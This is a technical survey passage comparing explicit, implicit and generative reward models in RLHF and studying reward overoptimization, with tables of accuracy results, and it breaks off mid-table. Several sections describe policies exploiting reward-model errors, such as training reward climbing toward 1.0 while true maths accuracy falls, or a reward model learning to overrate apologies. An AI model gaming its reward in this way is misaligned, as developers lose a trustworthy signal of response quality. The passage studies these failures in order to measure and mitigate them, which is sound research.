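With β = 0.03, a response that training made ten times as likely scores 0.07, whatever its original probability. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the score is a sum with one term for each token.

A generative reward model outputs its judgment as text. One version takes a single response, and its score is the probability that it outputs "yes" when prompted to judge whether the response is good. Another version takes both responses and predicts the label "A" or "B". This second version doesn't have to give each response a fixed score, so it could in principle represent circular preferences that the other designs can't.

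### Explicit and implicit models on other data sets

Lin and colleagues compared the explicit and implicit designs on three base models. They trained both designs on each of three data sets: UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF (Anthropic's human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness) and Arena (votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots). They tested each reward model on held-out pairs from its own data set and on five other data sets, which included summaries and answers to factual questions.

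| Base model | Trained on | Same data, explicit | Same data, implicit | Five others, explicit | Five others, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 75.3% | 74.6% | 62.2% | 59.2% |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8% | 70.8% | 64.1% | 59.7% |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 62.0% |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 79.1% | 81.2% | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7% | 75.3% | 68.3% | 66.3% |
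| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5% | 79.9% | 69.0% | 67.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 78.8% | 81.1% | 64.6% | 62.6% |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3% | 70.7% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6% | 81.7% | 69.2% | 66.4% |

The two designs have nearly the same average accuracy on familiar data, at 76.6% and 76.7%. On the other data sets, the explicit models average 66.3% and the implicit ones 63.5%. The clearest example is Gemma-2B trained on HH-RLHF, where both designs score 70.8% on familiar data but the explicit model scores 4.4 points higher on the other data sets.

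Accuracy fell by about 10 points for explicit models and 13 for implicit ones, so most of the fall is common to both designs. Some of it may come from harder pairs, and some from a change of judges, since GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and Nectar (one of the other test sets) while people labelled the rest. Neither cause directly explains the gap between the designs, because both were tested on the same pairs.

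In the detailed results for Gemma-2B, the implicit model sometimes did better than the explicit one. It was about a point better on both UltraFeedback and Nectar when trained on Arena, and 1.3 points better on summaries when trained on HH-RLHF. The average gaps are also smaller than those in the table, at 0.8 points for training on Arena, 2.4 for HH-RLHF and 3.1 for UltraFeedback, perhaps because the detailed results come from a single training run.

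On RewardBench, the Arena-trained implicit model beat its explicit counterpart by 60.1% to 56.3%. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because RewardBench, like Arena, contains chat. But the implicit model's largest lead, 11.6 points, was on reasoning. With each of the other two training sets, the explicit model averaged 6 or 7 points higher.

Moving to another data set changes many things at once, so Lin and colleagues also tested prompt shift and response shift separately, using Gemma-2B. The prompt test moved from Reddit posts to news articles, and the response test used new Llama 3 responses to UltraFeedback prompts. The implicit model was less accurate than the explicit one in both tests, so its weakness isn't confined to one kind of shift, at least for this small base model.

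The choice between an explicit and an implicit reward model also affected the policy trained with it. Lin and colleagues first trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback. The policy then wrote eight responses to each of a new set of prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst, and the policy trained on those pairs. After two rounds, its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

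Lin and colleagues attribute this difference to the explicit model's robustness, since both the prompts and the policy had changed. But with this base model and training set, the explicit model was already 2.7 points more accurate on familiar data. The policy may also have gained less from the implicit scores because they came from its own starting weights.

### Why an implicit reward depends on particular words

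In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize good responses without learning to write them. This contradicts one explanation for the gap, that an implicit reward model has the harder job because it must learn both. The model can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while its probability of writing a correct response grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If that probability starts at one in a billion and δ/β is 3, it need not rise above about 20 in a billion.

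They confirmed this with a puzzle whose correct response is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. A 1-billion-parameter implicit model picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit model. But the implicit model produced no valid routes when asked to write them.

Razin and colleagues' own explanation starts from a single training step. Suppose the step uses a pair in which A is better than B, and only the output layer changes. The explicit score of some new response y′ to a prompt x′ then changes in proportion to

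h(x′, y′) · ( h(x, A) − h(x, B) )

The new response's reward rises if its hidden state aligns more closely with A's than with B's. Hidden states largely reflect meaning, so the reward for a paraphrase of A should rise even if it shares no words with A.

For an implicit model, the corresponding formula has a term for every pair of a token in the new response and a token in A or B. Terms for matching tokens work as they do in the explicit case. Terms for different tokens can have the opposite sign, especially when the two tokens could replace each other in a sentence. Training can therefore lower the score of a response that means the same as A.

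A one-word example shows part of the problem. Suppose a language model answers "yes" with a probability of 30%, "no" with 30%, "certainly" with 20% and "never" with 20%. Training on pairs in which "yes" beats "no" might raise "yes" to 61.5% and lower "no" to 8.3%. The probabilities have to sum to one, so "certainly" and "never" both fall to 15.1%, and their implicit scores fall by the same amount. The reward model now scores "yes" above "no" but gives "certainly" and "never" the same score.

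Razin and colleagues proved that whenever training responses are one token long and the hidden states stay fixed, the implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens remains at exactly 50%. The explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if the hidden states separate good responses from bad ones.

For longer responses, four small language models were trained on sentences that agree or disagree with a statement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes" and "My judgement: no". The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these original sentences perfectly. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models were still always right, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time.

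An accuracy of 2% is too far below chance for the one-token theorem to explain, although the general formula allows it. The test used only two agreeing and two disagreeing paraphrases, so particular words may have had a large effect. For instance, both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as did half of the disagreeing sentences in training. An implicit model misled by that word would fit the theory, but such a low accuracy may be specific to these sentences.

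### New wording against new subjects

Razin and colleagues next trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French and Spanish, and the researchers judged 39 of 40 sampled paraphrases faithful. In a second experiment, they trained on 1,000 pairs of maths solutions from the RewardMATH data set. The explicit and implicit models had the same training data and loss. The generative models in the last column score a response by the probability they assign to "yes".

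| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased responses | 68.7% | 57.9% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback | French responses | 64.5% | 61.6% | 66.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Spanish responses | 66.2% | 61.2% | 67.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% | 49.7% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 56.5% |
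| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 78.6% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | 98.8% | 51.5% | 91.8% |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | 48.7% | 47.5% | 54.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% | 64.5% |

On the reworded and translated UltraFeedback responses, the explicit models trained on UltraFeedback average 66.5% accuracy and the implicit ones 60.2%. The implicit models score lower because they were already 10.6 points behind on the original responses. They lost 4.4 points under the shift, while the explicit models lost 8.7. The smaller loss does not fit Razin and colleagues' conclusion that implicit models are less robust to changes of wording.

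Razin and colleagues explain this by treating the ordinary test as a mild change of wording, since held-out responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. This explanation fits the theory, but it also means that the paraphrases and translations add little evidence for the theory, because the gap between the designs didn't widen when the wording changed further.

The amount of training data may explain why the two studies disagree about familiar data. Lin and colleagues' explicit models beat implicit ones by only 1.7 points on average when trained on about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, compared with 10.6 points here with 2,000 pairs. A larger training set covers more of the words that good and bad responses use, which should help an implicit model most. The studies used different base models and training settings, so this is only a likely explanation.

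When the subject changes, the order reverses and implicit models do better than explicit ones. Among models trained on UltraFeedback, the implicit ones average 72.0% on the maths and code tests and the explicit ones 62.1%. Most of this lead comes from RewardBench's maths pairs, which are also where the implicit models trained on RewardMATH do worst, 47 points behind the explicit ones. *reWordBench* showed that the correct and incorrect solutions in those pairs present their final answers in different formats. A learned preference for one format could produce either result, so neither is strong evidence of how well the models judge mathematics.

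The code results are more convincing. The implicit model was ahead in 13 of the 18 training runs on UltraFeedback and tied in the other 5. It was ahead in 16 of the 18 runs on RewardMATH. But each test set has only 200 pairs, so each accuracy in the table has a standard error of about 3 points. Averaging over models evaluated on the same test set doesn't remove this error.

These results qualify Lin and colleagues' conclusion that implicit models generalize less well. Their five other data sets consist mostly of chat, questions and summaries, so they barely test a move to code. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which cover maths and code, the Arena-trained implicit model beat the explicit one, which agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding. But when Lin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, the explicit model was 11 points ahead in the same category. The advantage of implicit models in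 new subjects may therefore depend on the base model, or hold only when there is little preference data.

### Generative models that compare two responses

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compared explicit reward models, which it calls discriminative, with generative ones that predict the label of the better response, "A" or "B". Both kinds started from the same Llama 3 models and were trained on the same 400,000 preference pairs from Unified-Feedback. The table gives their accuracy on 1,000 held-out pairs and on two outside tests, one of which, HHH-Alignment, covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

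| Base model and design | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, explicit | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| 8B, explicit with added text loss | 72.7% | 77.4% | 79.7% |
| 8B, generative | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| 8B, GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| 3B, explicit | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| 3B, explicit with added text loss | 65.6% | 71.2% | 72.4% |
| 3B, generative | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |
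| 3B, GRAM | 70.6% | 83.6% | 81.9% |

The plain explicit models score 2.5 to 3 points higher than the plain generative models on familiar data, but 6 points lower on RewardBench. The RewardBench difference is more reliable, because with 1,000 test pairs a difference of 2.5 points could be chance.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the explicit model overfits because its loss gives a strong signal for learning a simple mapping from text to score, whereas the generative task is noisier and harder. The rows with an added text loss, where the explicit model also trains on the ordinary language-modelling objective, partly support this. The added loss closes more than half of the gap on RewardBench and nearly all of it on HHH-Alignment for the 8-billion-parameter model, but it lowers the smaller model's accuracy on all three tests.

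The plain comparison matches base model, data and scale well, but the generative model reads both responses together, while the explicit model scores each one alone. Razin and colleagues also tested generative models that scored responses one at a time. When trained on UltraFeedback, these were on average about as accurate as explicit models under both changed wording (66.6% against 66.5%) and new subjects (61.6% against 62.1%). Reading the two responses together may therefore matter more than answering in words.

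The comparison between the full GRAM method and the explicit models isn't matched, because GRAM first trains the model to write two responses to each prompt, which needs no preference labels. It then trains on labels with label smoothing, which trains the model towards 90% confidence in the correct label instead of 100%. Label smoothing alone raised the 8-billion-parameter generative model's RewardBench accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the first stage probably accounts for much of GRAM's lead.

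That stage can also help prepare a reward model for a new domain. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, which gave 56.5% accuracy. Adding 100,000 unlabelled response pairs from other tasks raised it to 67.4%, and using unlabelled summaries instead raised it to 74.7%. Unlabelled pairs are much cheaper to collect than judgments, so this could be useful where labels are scarce.

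Later results for generative models outside their training domains are mixed. *RM-OPD* (2026) combines generative models trained separately on three specialist subjects into one. On ordinary chat pairs from RM-Bench, the combined model scored 61.0%, compared with 59.4% for the untrained base model and 58.1% for a model trained on the three subjects together. On creative writing pairs from another benchmark, the combined model scored 2.8 points lower than the jointly trained model. Reward training in some subjects evidently does little to improve a generative model's judgment in others.

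*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for generative value models, or critics, which predict the reward that an unfinished response will eventually earn. The generative critic's error was only modestly lower than the explicit critic's on familiar maths problems, but less than half as large on harder competition problems. Critics have a different task from reward models, so this is indirect evidence about ranking responses.

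*RRC* (2026) reports that generative models rank responses much better than explicit models trained on the same preference data, but lose most of this advantage when they supply scores for reinforcement learning. The paper's explanation is that generative models learn to compare responses, and the probability of a label is a poor substitute for a score.

### Judges that reason before answering

A generative reward model can also write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that do this with judges that give only a verdict. Its gold model, built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as better. The gold model then labelled other human-written stories to train Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

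When tested on human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. The judges then had to compare stories written by a policy in training, which is a response shift. In seven of eight matched settings, the answer-only judges produced policies with a higher peak rating from the gold model. This suggests that reasoning judges may lose more accuracy on the policy's stories, but Raychev and colleagues didn't measure agreement on those pairs. The training methods also differed, since the answer-only judges used supervised learning and the reasoning judges used reinforcement learning.

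In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with general instructions. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. After training on its scores, Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning agreed with it about equally well on held-out responses. The gold judge's scores eventually fell for policies trained against the judges without reasoning, but were high for policies trained against the reasoning judges. Some responses scored highly by exploiting weaknesses in the gold judge, so the high scores don't show that the responses were good.

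The two studies may disagree because each gold model resembles the judges that did well under it. Raychev and colleagues' gold model answers without reasoning and was trained with the same supervised method as the answer-only judges. Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasons, and their reasoning judges were first trained to imitate its reasoning. Judges trained without that reasoning were less effective. Gao and colleagues had warned that similarity between gold and proxy models could have this effect. Raychev and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation with a different judge, but the result was inconclusive.

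## Accuracy as the policy is trained

Policy training makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares this to selective inference, the statistical problem that arises when researchers use the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. Translating a test set or switching to a new generator also changes the reward model's inputs, but without regard to where it makes mistakes.

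### How optimization selects errors

Suppose 1% of a model's responses contain a flaw, such as an invented reference, and the reward model always scores a flawed response above a sound one. This affects the ranking only when exactly one response in a pair is flawed, because the undeserved advantage cancels when both are. About 2% of random pairs (2 × 0.01 × 0.99) have exactly one flawed response, so the flaw lowers ranking accuracy by at most about 2 points, which a test with 1,000 pairs could easily miss.

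Best-of-N sampling makes the reward model much more likely to select a flawed sample. If each sample has a 1% chance of being flawed, the probability that at least one of 64 is flawed is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%, and in those cases the reward model selects a flawed one.

| Samples drawn | Chance that the selected response is flawed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% |
| 16 | 14.9% |
| 64 | 47.4% |
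| 256 | 92.4% |

Policy training can have a similar effect even if the flaw adds only a little to the score. The best policy under the KL penalty reweights responses by exp(r/β), as in the derivation of DPO. Suppose β is 0.1, the flaw adds 0.5 to the score, and flawed and sound responses otherwise have the same distribution of scores. Training then multiplies the odds of a flaw by e⁵, or about 148, so a flaw that was in 1% of responses before training is in about 60% afterward.

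Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study the general case for best-of-N. The average true quality of the selected response is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

where u is a response's rank by reward score among all the responses the model might write to a prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and Q(u) is the average true quality at that rank. As N grows, the factor N · u^(N−1) puts almost all the weight on ranks close to 1. Ranking accuracy averages over all ranks, so it barely reflects the part of the curve that decides the outcome. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning, where its theory attributes overoptimization mainly to errors among high-reward responses.

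Gui and colleagues proved that the effect of a very large N depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. If they are normally distributed with the same spread for every response, selection keeps improving quality. If they are heavy-tailed, meaning very large errors are more common, an extreme score eventually carries almost no information, and the selected response is no better than a random one. Selection can even do worse than random if the errors are normally distributed but larger for bad responses. In one such simulation, quality declined at large N even though the reward model ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

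Real reward models did much better than these worst cases. Gui and colleagues tested them on existing sets of 32 responses per prompt, covering five tasks with checkable answers. Quality rarely declined as N grew, and all the declines were in code generation. A measure based only on the top-scoring responses predicted where a limit on N would help, but no better than ordinary ranking accuracy did. However, a set of 32 responses would usually miss a rare flaw. A flaw that occurs in 1 response in 1,000 would appear in only about 3% of such sets.

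When a reward model called Tulu scored maths solutions without the question, the share of correct selections peaked at N = 4 solutions per problem and was 6 points lower at N = 256. The share did not fall significantly when a masked question replaced the original, so the unfamiliar format probably caused the drop rather than the missing information.

Best-of-N can only choose among responses sampled from the starting model. Training can make the policy produce responses that the starting model would almost never generate, so it may expose reward model errors that best-of-N doesn't.

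Selecting for high reward can make a policy worse even without a learned reward model. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes training with a hand-written reward that gave points for searching, using the right format and including citations that looked well grounded. By step 1,000, the training score was about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers to held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. A hand-written rule has no training data, so the policy can't move away from it. With a learned reward model, the policy can exploit errors that were present from the start and also reach unfamiliar responses on which the model makes new errors.

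### Accuracy on the policy's own samples

Most studies of overoptimization plot the reward model's score against some measure of true quality. Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, also measured ranking accuracy on the policy's current samples. They used four tasks for which a program can calculate the true reward:

- Word Collector: use as many as possible of 30 common words in a short response.
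- Unique Nouns: use as many different nouns as possible.
- Contrastive Distillation: write text that a larger language model finds much more probable than a smaller one does.
- Math Expressions: work out an arithmetic expression step by step, with a penalty for departing from the correct working.

A fixed reward model, trained on 50,000 comparisons, labelled new pairs of responses from the policy, and the policy trained on those pairs with DPO. On most tasks, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current samples fell during training. The fall was especially large on Word Collector and Math Expressions, and at some points accuracy was about 50%, which is no better than chance.

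Harder pairs may explain part of the fall, but a second experiment suggests they don't explain all of it. D2PO starts with a reward model trained on only 1,600 comparisons and updates it with true labels for some of the policy's current samples. On Word Collector, it collected two true labels for every 32 pairs used to train the policy. The updated reward model stayed above chance and sometimes became more accurate during training, while the starting model, without updates, was often less accurate on the same samples. So these pairs still contained differences that a reward model could learn.

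The updated model was trained on up to 4,000 more labels than the starting one. That difference can't explain why the accuracy of the model trained on 50,000 comparisons fell to chance, although that model was tested on samples from a different run. The source of the labels seems to matter more than their number.

Singhal and colleagues also tested how quickly a reward model adapts. They gave explicit and implicit reward models 5 or 50 new labels on samples from the first sixteenth of a training run, then tested them on pairs from the next sixteenth.

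| Task | Explicit: 0, 5 and 50 new labels | Implicit: 0, 5 and 50 new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Word Collector | 57%, 59.5%, 60% | 56%, 56%, 56% |
| Contrastive Distillation | 53%, 57%, 55% | 44%, 44%, 44% |
| Unique Nouns | 48%, 56%, 56% | 41%, 41%, 41% |

Each test set had 250 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, and the researchers call the results inconclusive. Still, five labels raised the explicit model's accuracy on Unique Nouns from near chance to 56% and didn't change the implicit model's.

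These tasks used language models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and artificial rewards. In a more realistic test with Llama 2 7B and a strong reward model as the gold standard, the updates helped earlier in training, but by less. Later work suggests a similar limit. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on updated human feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less. Meta's weekly comparisons for Llama 2 were an early and very expensive version of this approach.

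Accuracy on pairs of current samples can also recover because nearly all of the policy's responses have come to share a flaw. The table shows how accuracy changes as the flaw discussed earlier, which the reward model always overrates, spreads through the policy's responses, assuming that the model is 80% accurate when both responses are flawed or both are sound.

| Current responses with the flaw | Two current responses | One current response and one from the starting model |
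|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 78% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 99% | 78% | 2% |

Once nearly every response has a flaw that the reward model favors, few pairs of current responses differ in it, so accuracy on those pairs looks normal again. Comparing current responses with the starting model's responses reveals the problem.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired all the responses that a policy wrote during RLHF with the starting model's responses to the same prompts. A gold model labeled the pairs. They called a response unsupported if it contained a token that, according to a model of the reward model's training data, would not occur at that point.

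The reward model was 75.91% accurate on pairs with supported responses, about the same as on its ordinary test set, and 58.10% on pairs with unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses grew during training, which would lower overall accuracy even if accuracy within each group stayed the same. For example, a rise in that share from 10% to 50% would lower overall accuracy by about 7 points.

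This is direct evidence that accuracy falls on responses unlike the training data. But training has also selected the unsupported responses that remain common late in training for their high reward model scores, so the 18-point gap may reflect both unfamiliarity and errors favored by this selection. In practice, classifying a response as unsupported also depends on a cutoff, because language models rarely give a token a probability of exactly zero.

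Dai and colleagues use the classification to give unsupported tokens the lowest possible value during training, so the policy learns to avoid them. They leave the values of other tokens unchanged. This keeps the policy where the reward model is more accurate, but does not make the reward model accurate elsewhere. It would not remove a flaw that the reward model scores too highly if that flaw was already common in the training data.

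### Reweighting the original comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues tried to keep the reward model accurate without any new labels. They assume that the reward model is misspecified. With unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's responses, training finds the parameters θ° that have the lowest average loss on those responses. At a later step t, the policy writes different responses, and other parameters θ* have the lowest loss on them. By definition,

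loss of θ° on the responses at step t ≥ loss of θ* on the responses at step t

and the two are typically equal only at the first step. An estimate is inconsistent if it doesn't converge to the right value as the data grow. Here θ° is an inconsistent estimate of θ*, so the policy's updates generally point in the wrong direction too.

The remedy is to multiply each comparison's loss by Shimodaira's ratio of target to source frequency, called an importance weight. The prompts and the judges don't change, so their probabilities cancel, and the weight of a comparison is

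w = π_t(A | x) · π_t(B | x) / ( π₀(A | x) · π₀(B | x) )

where π₀ is the starting policy and π_t the current one. If the current policy is three times as likely to write A and half as likely to write B, the comparison counts 1.5 times. Researchers can calculate these probabilities for the existing responses, but only if they have the policy that wrote them. The method therefore can't use comparisons from unknown sources.

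Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues work in rounds. They train a reward model on the original comparisons and run PPO until the policy has generated 100,000 samples. Then they calculate the weights, train a new reward model on the weighted comparisons, and continue PPO from the current policy. They also measure the KL penalty from the policy at the start of the new round instead of the original policy, and reset PPO's value network, which predicts future reward.

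The first test of this method was a toy task in which the policy picks a point in a square and the true reward is a bumpy surface. The reward model had only four hidden units, so it couldn't represent the whole surface. Its ranking accuracy on current samples fell quickly, and the true reward got worse after an initial improvement. Retraining the reward model with weights after 200,000 samples made it more accurate near the current policy. Three rounds brought the policy close to the best possible reward, while ordinary PPO stopped improving.

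In the language experiments, a gold reward model labelled 278,496 comparisons and evaluated the trained policies. The table shows how often it preferred a policy's response to a reference response.

| Policy and task | Ordinary training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
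| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. For summaries, ordinary PPO and the three-round method trained on the same number of samples, so the gains don't come from longer training. With GPT-4.1 nano instead of the gold model as labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The method clearly produces better policies, at least on summaries, but it is less clear that importance weighting is the reason.

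The weights in the language experiments are so weak that the new reward model learns from almost the same data as the old one. Raw weights would be unusable, because if the logarithms of two weights differ by 10, one comparison counts 22,000 times as much as the other. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001. This alone would reduce a log ratio of 100, which corresponds to a raw weight with 44 digits, to a factor of about 1.1. They also cap the ratio at 10 before applying the exponent, so no comparison can count more than 1.0023 times as much as one whose probability hasn't changed. Comparisons that have become less probable can lose more weight, but one with a log ratio of −100 still has a weight of about 0.9.

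They justify the exponent by saying that, for responses of about 100 tokens, it approximates the geometric mean of the ratios for individual tokens. But for a pair with 212 tokens in total, the geometric mean would need an exponent of about 0.005, five times the one they used. Larger exponents make the weights stronger, and at 0.03 a log ratio of 100 becomes a factor of 20. But stronger weights didn't consistently improve the results. Without the cap, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. One would expect a clearer trend if the weights were producing the gain.

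A separate set of runs with Pythia 1B tested parts of the method.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The other 4.2 points could come from the weights, from the resets in combination with the new reference, or simply from training another reward model. Even with the same data, a new reward model will make somewhat different mistakes, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first may gain less from the second. Retraining with equal weights would test this last explanation, but the ablations don't include it. Each ablation is also a single run, and PPO's win rate in the main experiment had a standard deviation of 2.7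 points between runs, so a difference of 4.2 points could be chance.

Ackermann and colleagues also report only win rates and gold scores for the language experiments. They show only in the toy task that reweighting restores ranking accuracy on the policy's own samples, and they used the full weights there.

Reweighting the original comparisons, even with ideal weights, can't add information about responses they don't contain. If the starting policy shows a flaw in one response in a million, the 556,992 responses in the comparisons probably include no examples of it. Training can still make the flaw common if the reward model overrates it. Fresh labels on the policy's samples would then reveal the mistake.

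Other methods update the reward model with information from the policy. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) retrains it by self-supervision on groups of the policy's own responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lets the reward model adapt to the policy's changing hidden states, and describes a reward model that had learned to overrate apologies. Such updates may help a reward model keep up with new kinds of responses, but without outside judgments, self-supervision provides little evidence that an apology deserves a lower score.

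### A judge that stayed close to the truth

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report a run in which the reward stayed close to the truth. They trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on maths problems for 100 steps. The reward came from a 26-billion-parameter judge that estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is correct. The judge didn't see the reference answers, but the researchers used them to check all 25,600 samples in each run.

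Throughout training, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true share of correct answers. If the policy had been exploiting the judge, the reward would have risen relative to that share. The policy's accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of test problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the answer key as the reward gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave only 72.8%, so most of the gain came from the judge's scores. The researchers had calibrated the judge on solutions by four other language models, so it was scoring a model outside its calibration data.

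A steady average doesn't prove that the ranking stayed accurate, because excessive rewards for some wrong answers can offset low rewards for right ones. Over the whole run, a random correct answer scored higher than a random wrong one 95.6% of the time. This figure compares answers to different problems, so it partly measures how well the judge separates easy problems from hard ones. In a harder test, where only one of eight attempts at the same problem was correct, the judge gave that attempt the highest score 59.3% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. Both figures combine all 100 steps, so they don't show whether ranking changed during training.

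Maths with checkable answers may be an easier case than ordinary preference data. A strong judge can often work out the answer itself, and polished writing doesn't make a wrong answer correct. This judge was also about 15 times as large as the policy, so it may have recognized most of the mistakes the policy could make. Chat has no correct answer to check against, because quality depends on things like tone and level of detail.

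In a separate test, the judge was less reliable on code than on maths. Before calibration, 87% of the maths solutions it scored above 0.9 were correct, compared with 74% of the coding solutions. Gui and colleagues also found their failures at large N in code generation, where a program can look right and still fail a hidden test.

But checkable answers don't always prevent the problem. In *Cooper* (2025), a policy trained against a fixed reward model collapsed around step 120, when the policy's accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 58% to below 52% while its training reward rose to nearly 1.0. Updating the reward model alongside the policy prevented the collapse. If the run with the fixed reward model had stopped after 100 steps, that model might have looked safe too.

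The divergence can come much later. In one run that Raychev and colleagues report in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the gold model fell from 803 to 502. Step counts aren't directly comparable across studies, because batch sizes, learning rates and KL penalties differ, but these runs suggest that 100 steps is a short test.

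The policy also had limited opportunity to exploit the judge, because in 57% of the groups of eight answers, all were right or all were wrong, which gave the policy almost no useful signal. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that they used one random seed, one policy and one subject, and that they haven't trained a policy against an ordinary reward model for comparison. They work for FuturixAI, the company that built the judge, so an independent replication would be valuable.

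Changing the problems affected the judge more than the 100 steps of training did. In another run, the policy trained for 50 steps only on problems that it had mostly failed before. The judge's average estimate was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct, so the judge had gone from slightly too cautious to clearly overconfident. It accepted 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout the run, which suggests that the overconfidence came from the harder problems and not from the policy learning to exploit the judge.

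## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the trained policy

Developers usually pick a reward model by its score on a fixed benchmark, since training a policy against every candidate would take far more compute. This makes sense if reward models with higher scores also produce better policies. To test this, researchers take several reward models, use each one for best-of-N, DPO or PPO, and calculate the correlation between the benchmark scores and the quality of the results. Pearson's correlation, r, measures how close the relationship between the two is to a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman's correlation is the same measure calculated on ranks.

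A high correlation doesn't mean that a reward model is as accurate on the policy's own samples as it is on the benchmark. Suppose three reward models score 70%, 75% and 80% on a benchmark, but 55%, 60% and 65% on samples from the policies trained against them. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, yet each model is 15 points less accurate on the policy's samples. *D2PO* measured accuracy on the policy's own samples directly and found that it fell during training, but most experiments compare only the benchmark score and the final result.

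### Ten reward models with different amounts of label noise

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 105,000 preference pairs, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Every model took a turn as the gold reward model while the other nine served as proxies, which gives 90 combinations. The researchers then optimized Llama 3 8B Instruct against each reward model, once with best-of-1,280 and once with PPO without a KL penalty, using the 2,733 distinct prompts in RewardBench. They measured the result as

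share of possible gain = (gold score using the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score using the gold model − starting gold score)

If the gold score rises from 1 to 3 when the policy trains on the gold model, but only from 1 to 2.5 when it trains on the proxy, the share is 75%. The table shows how well a proxy's accuracy on RewardBench's pairs predicted this share.

| Measure | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
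|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
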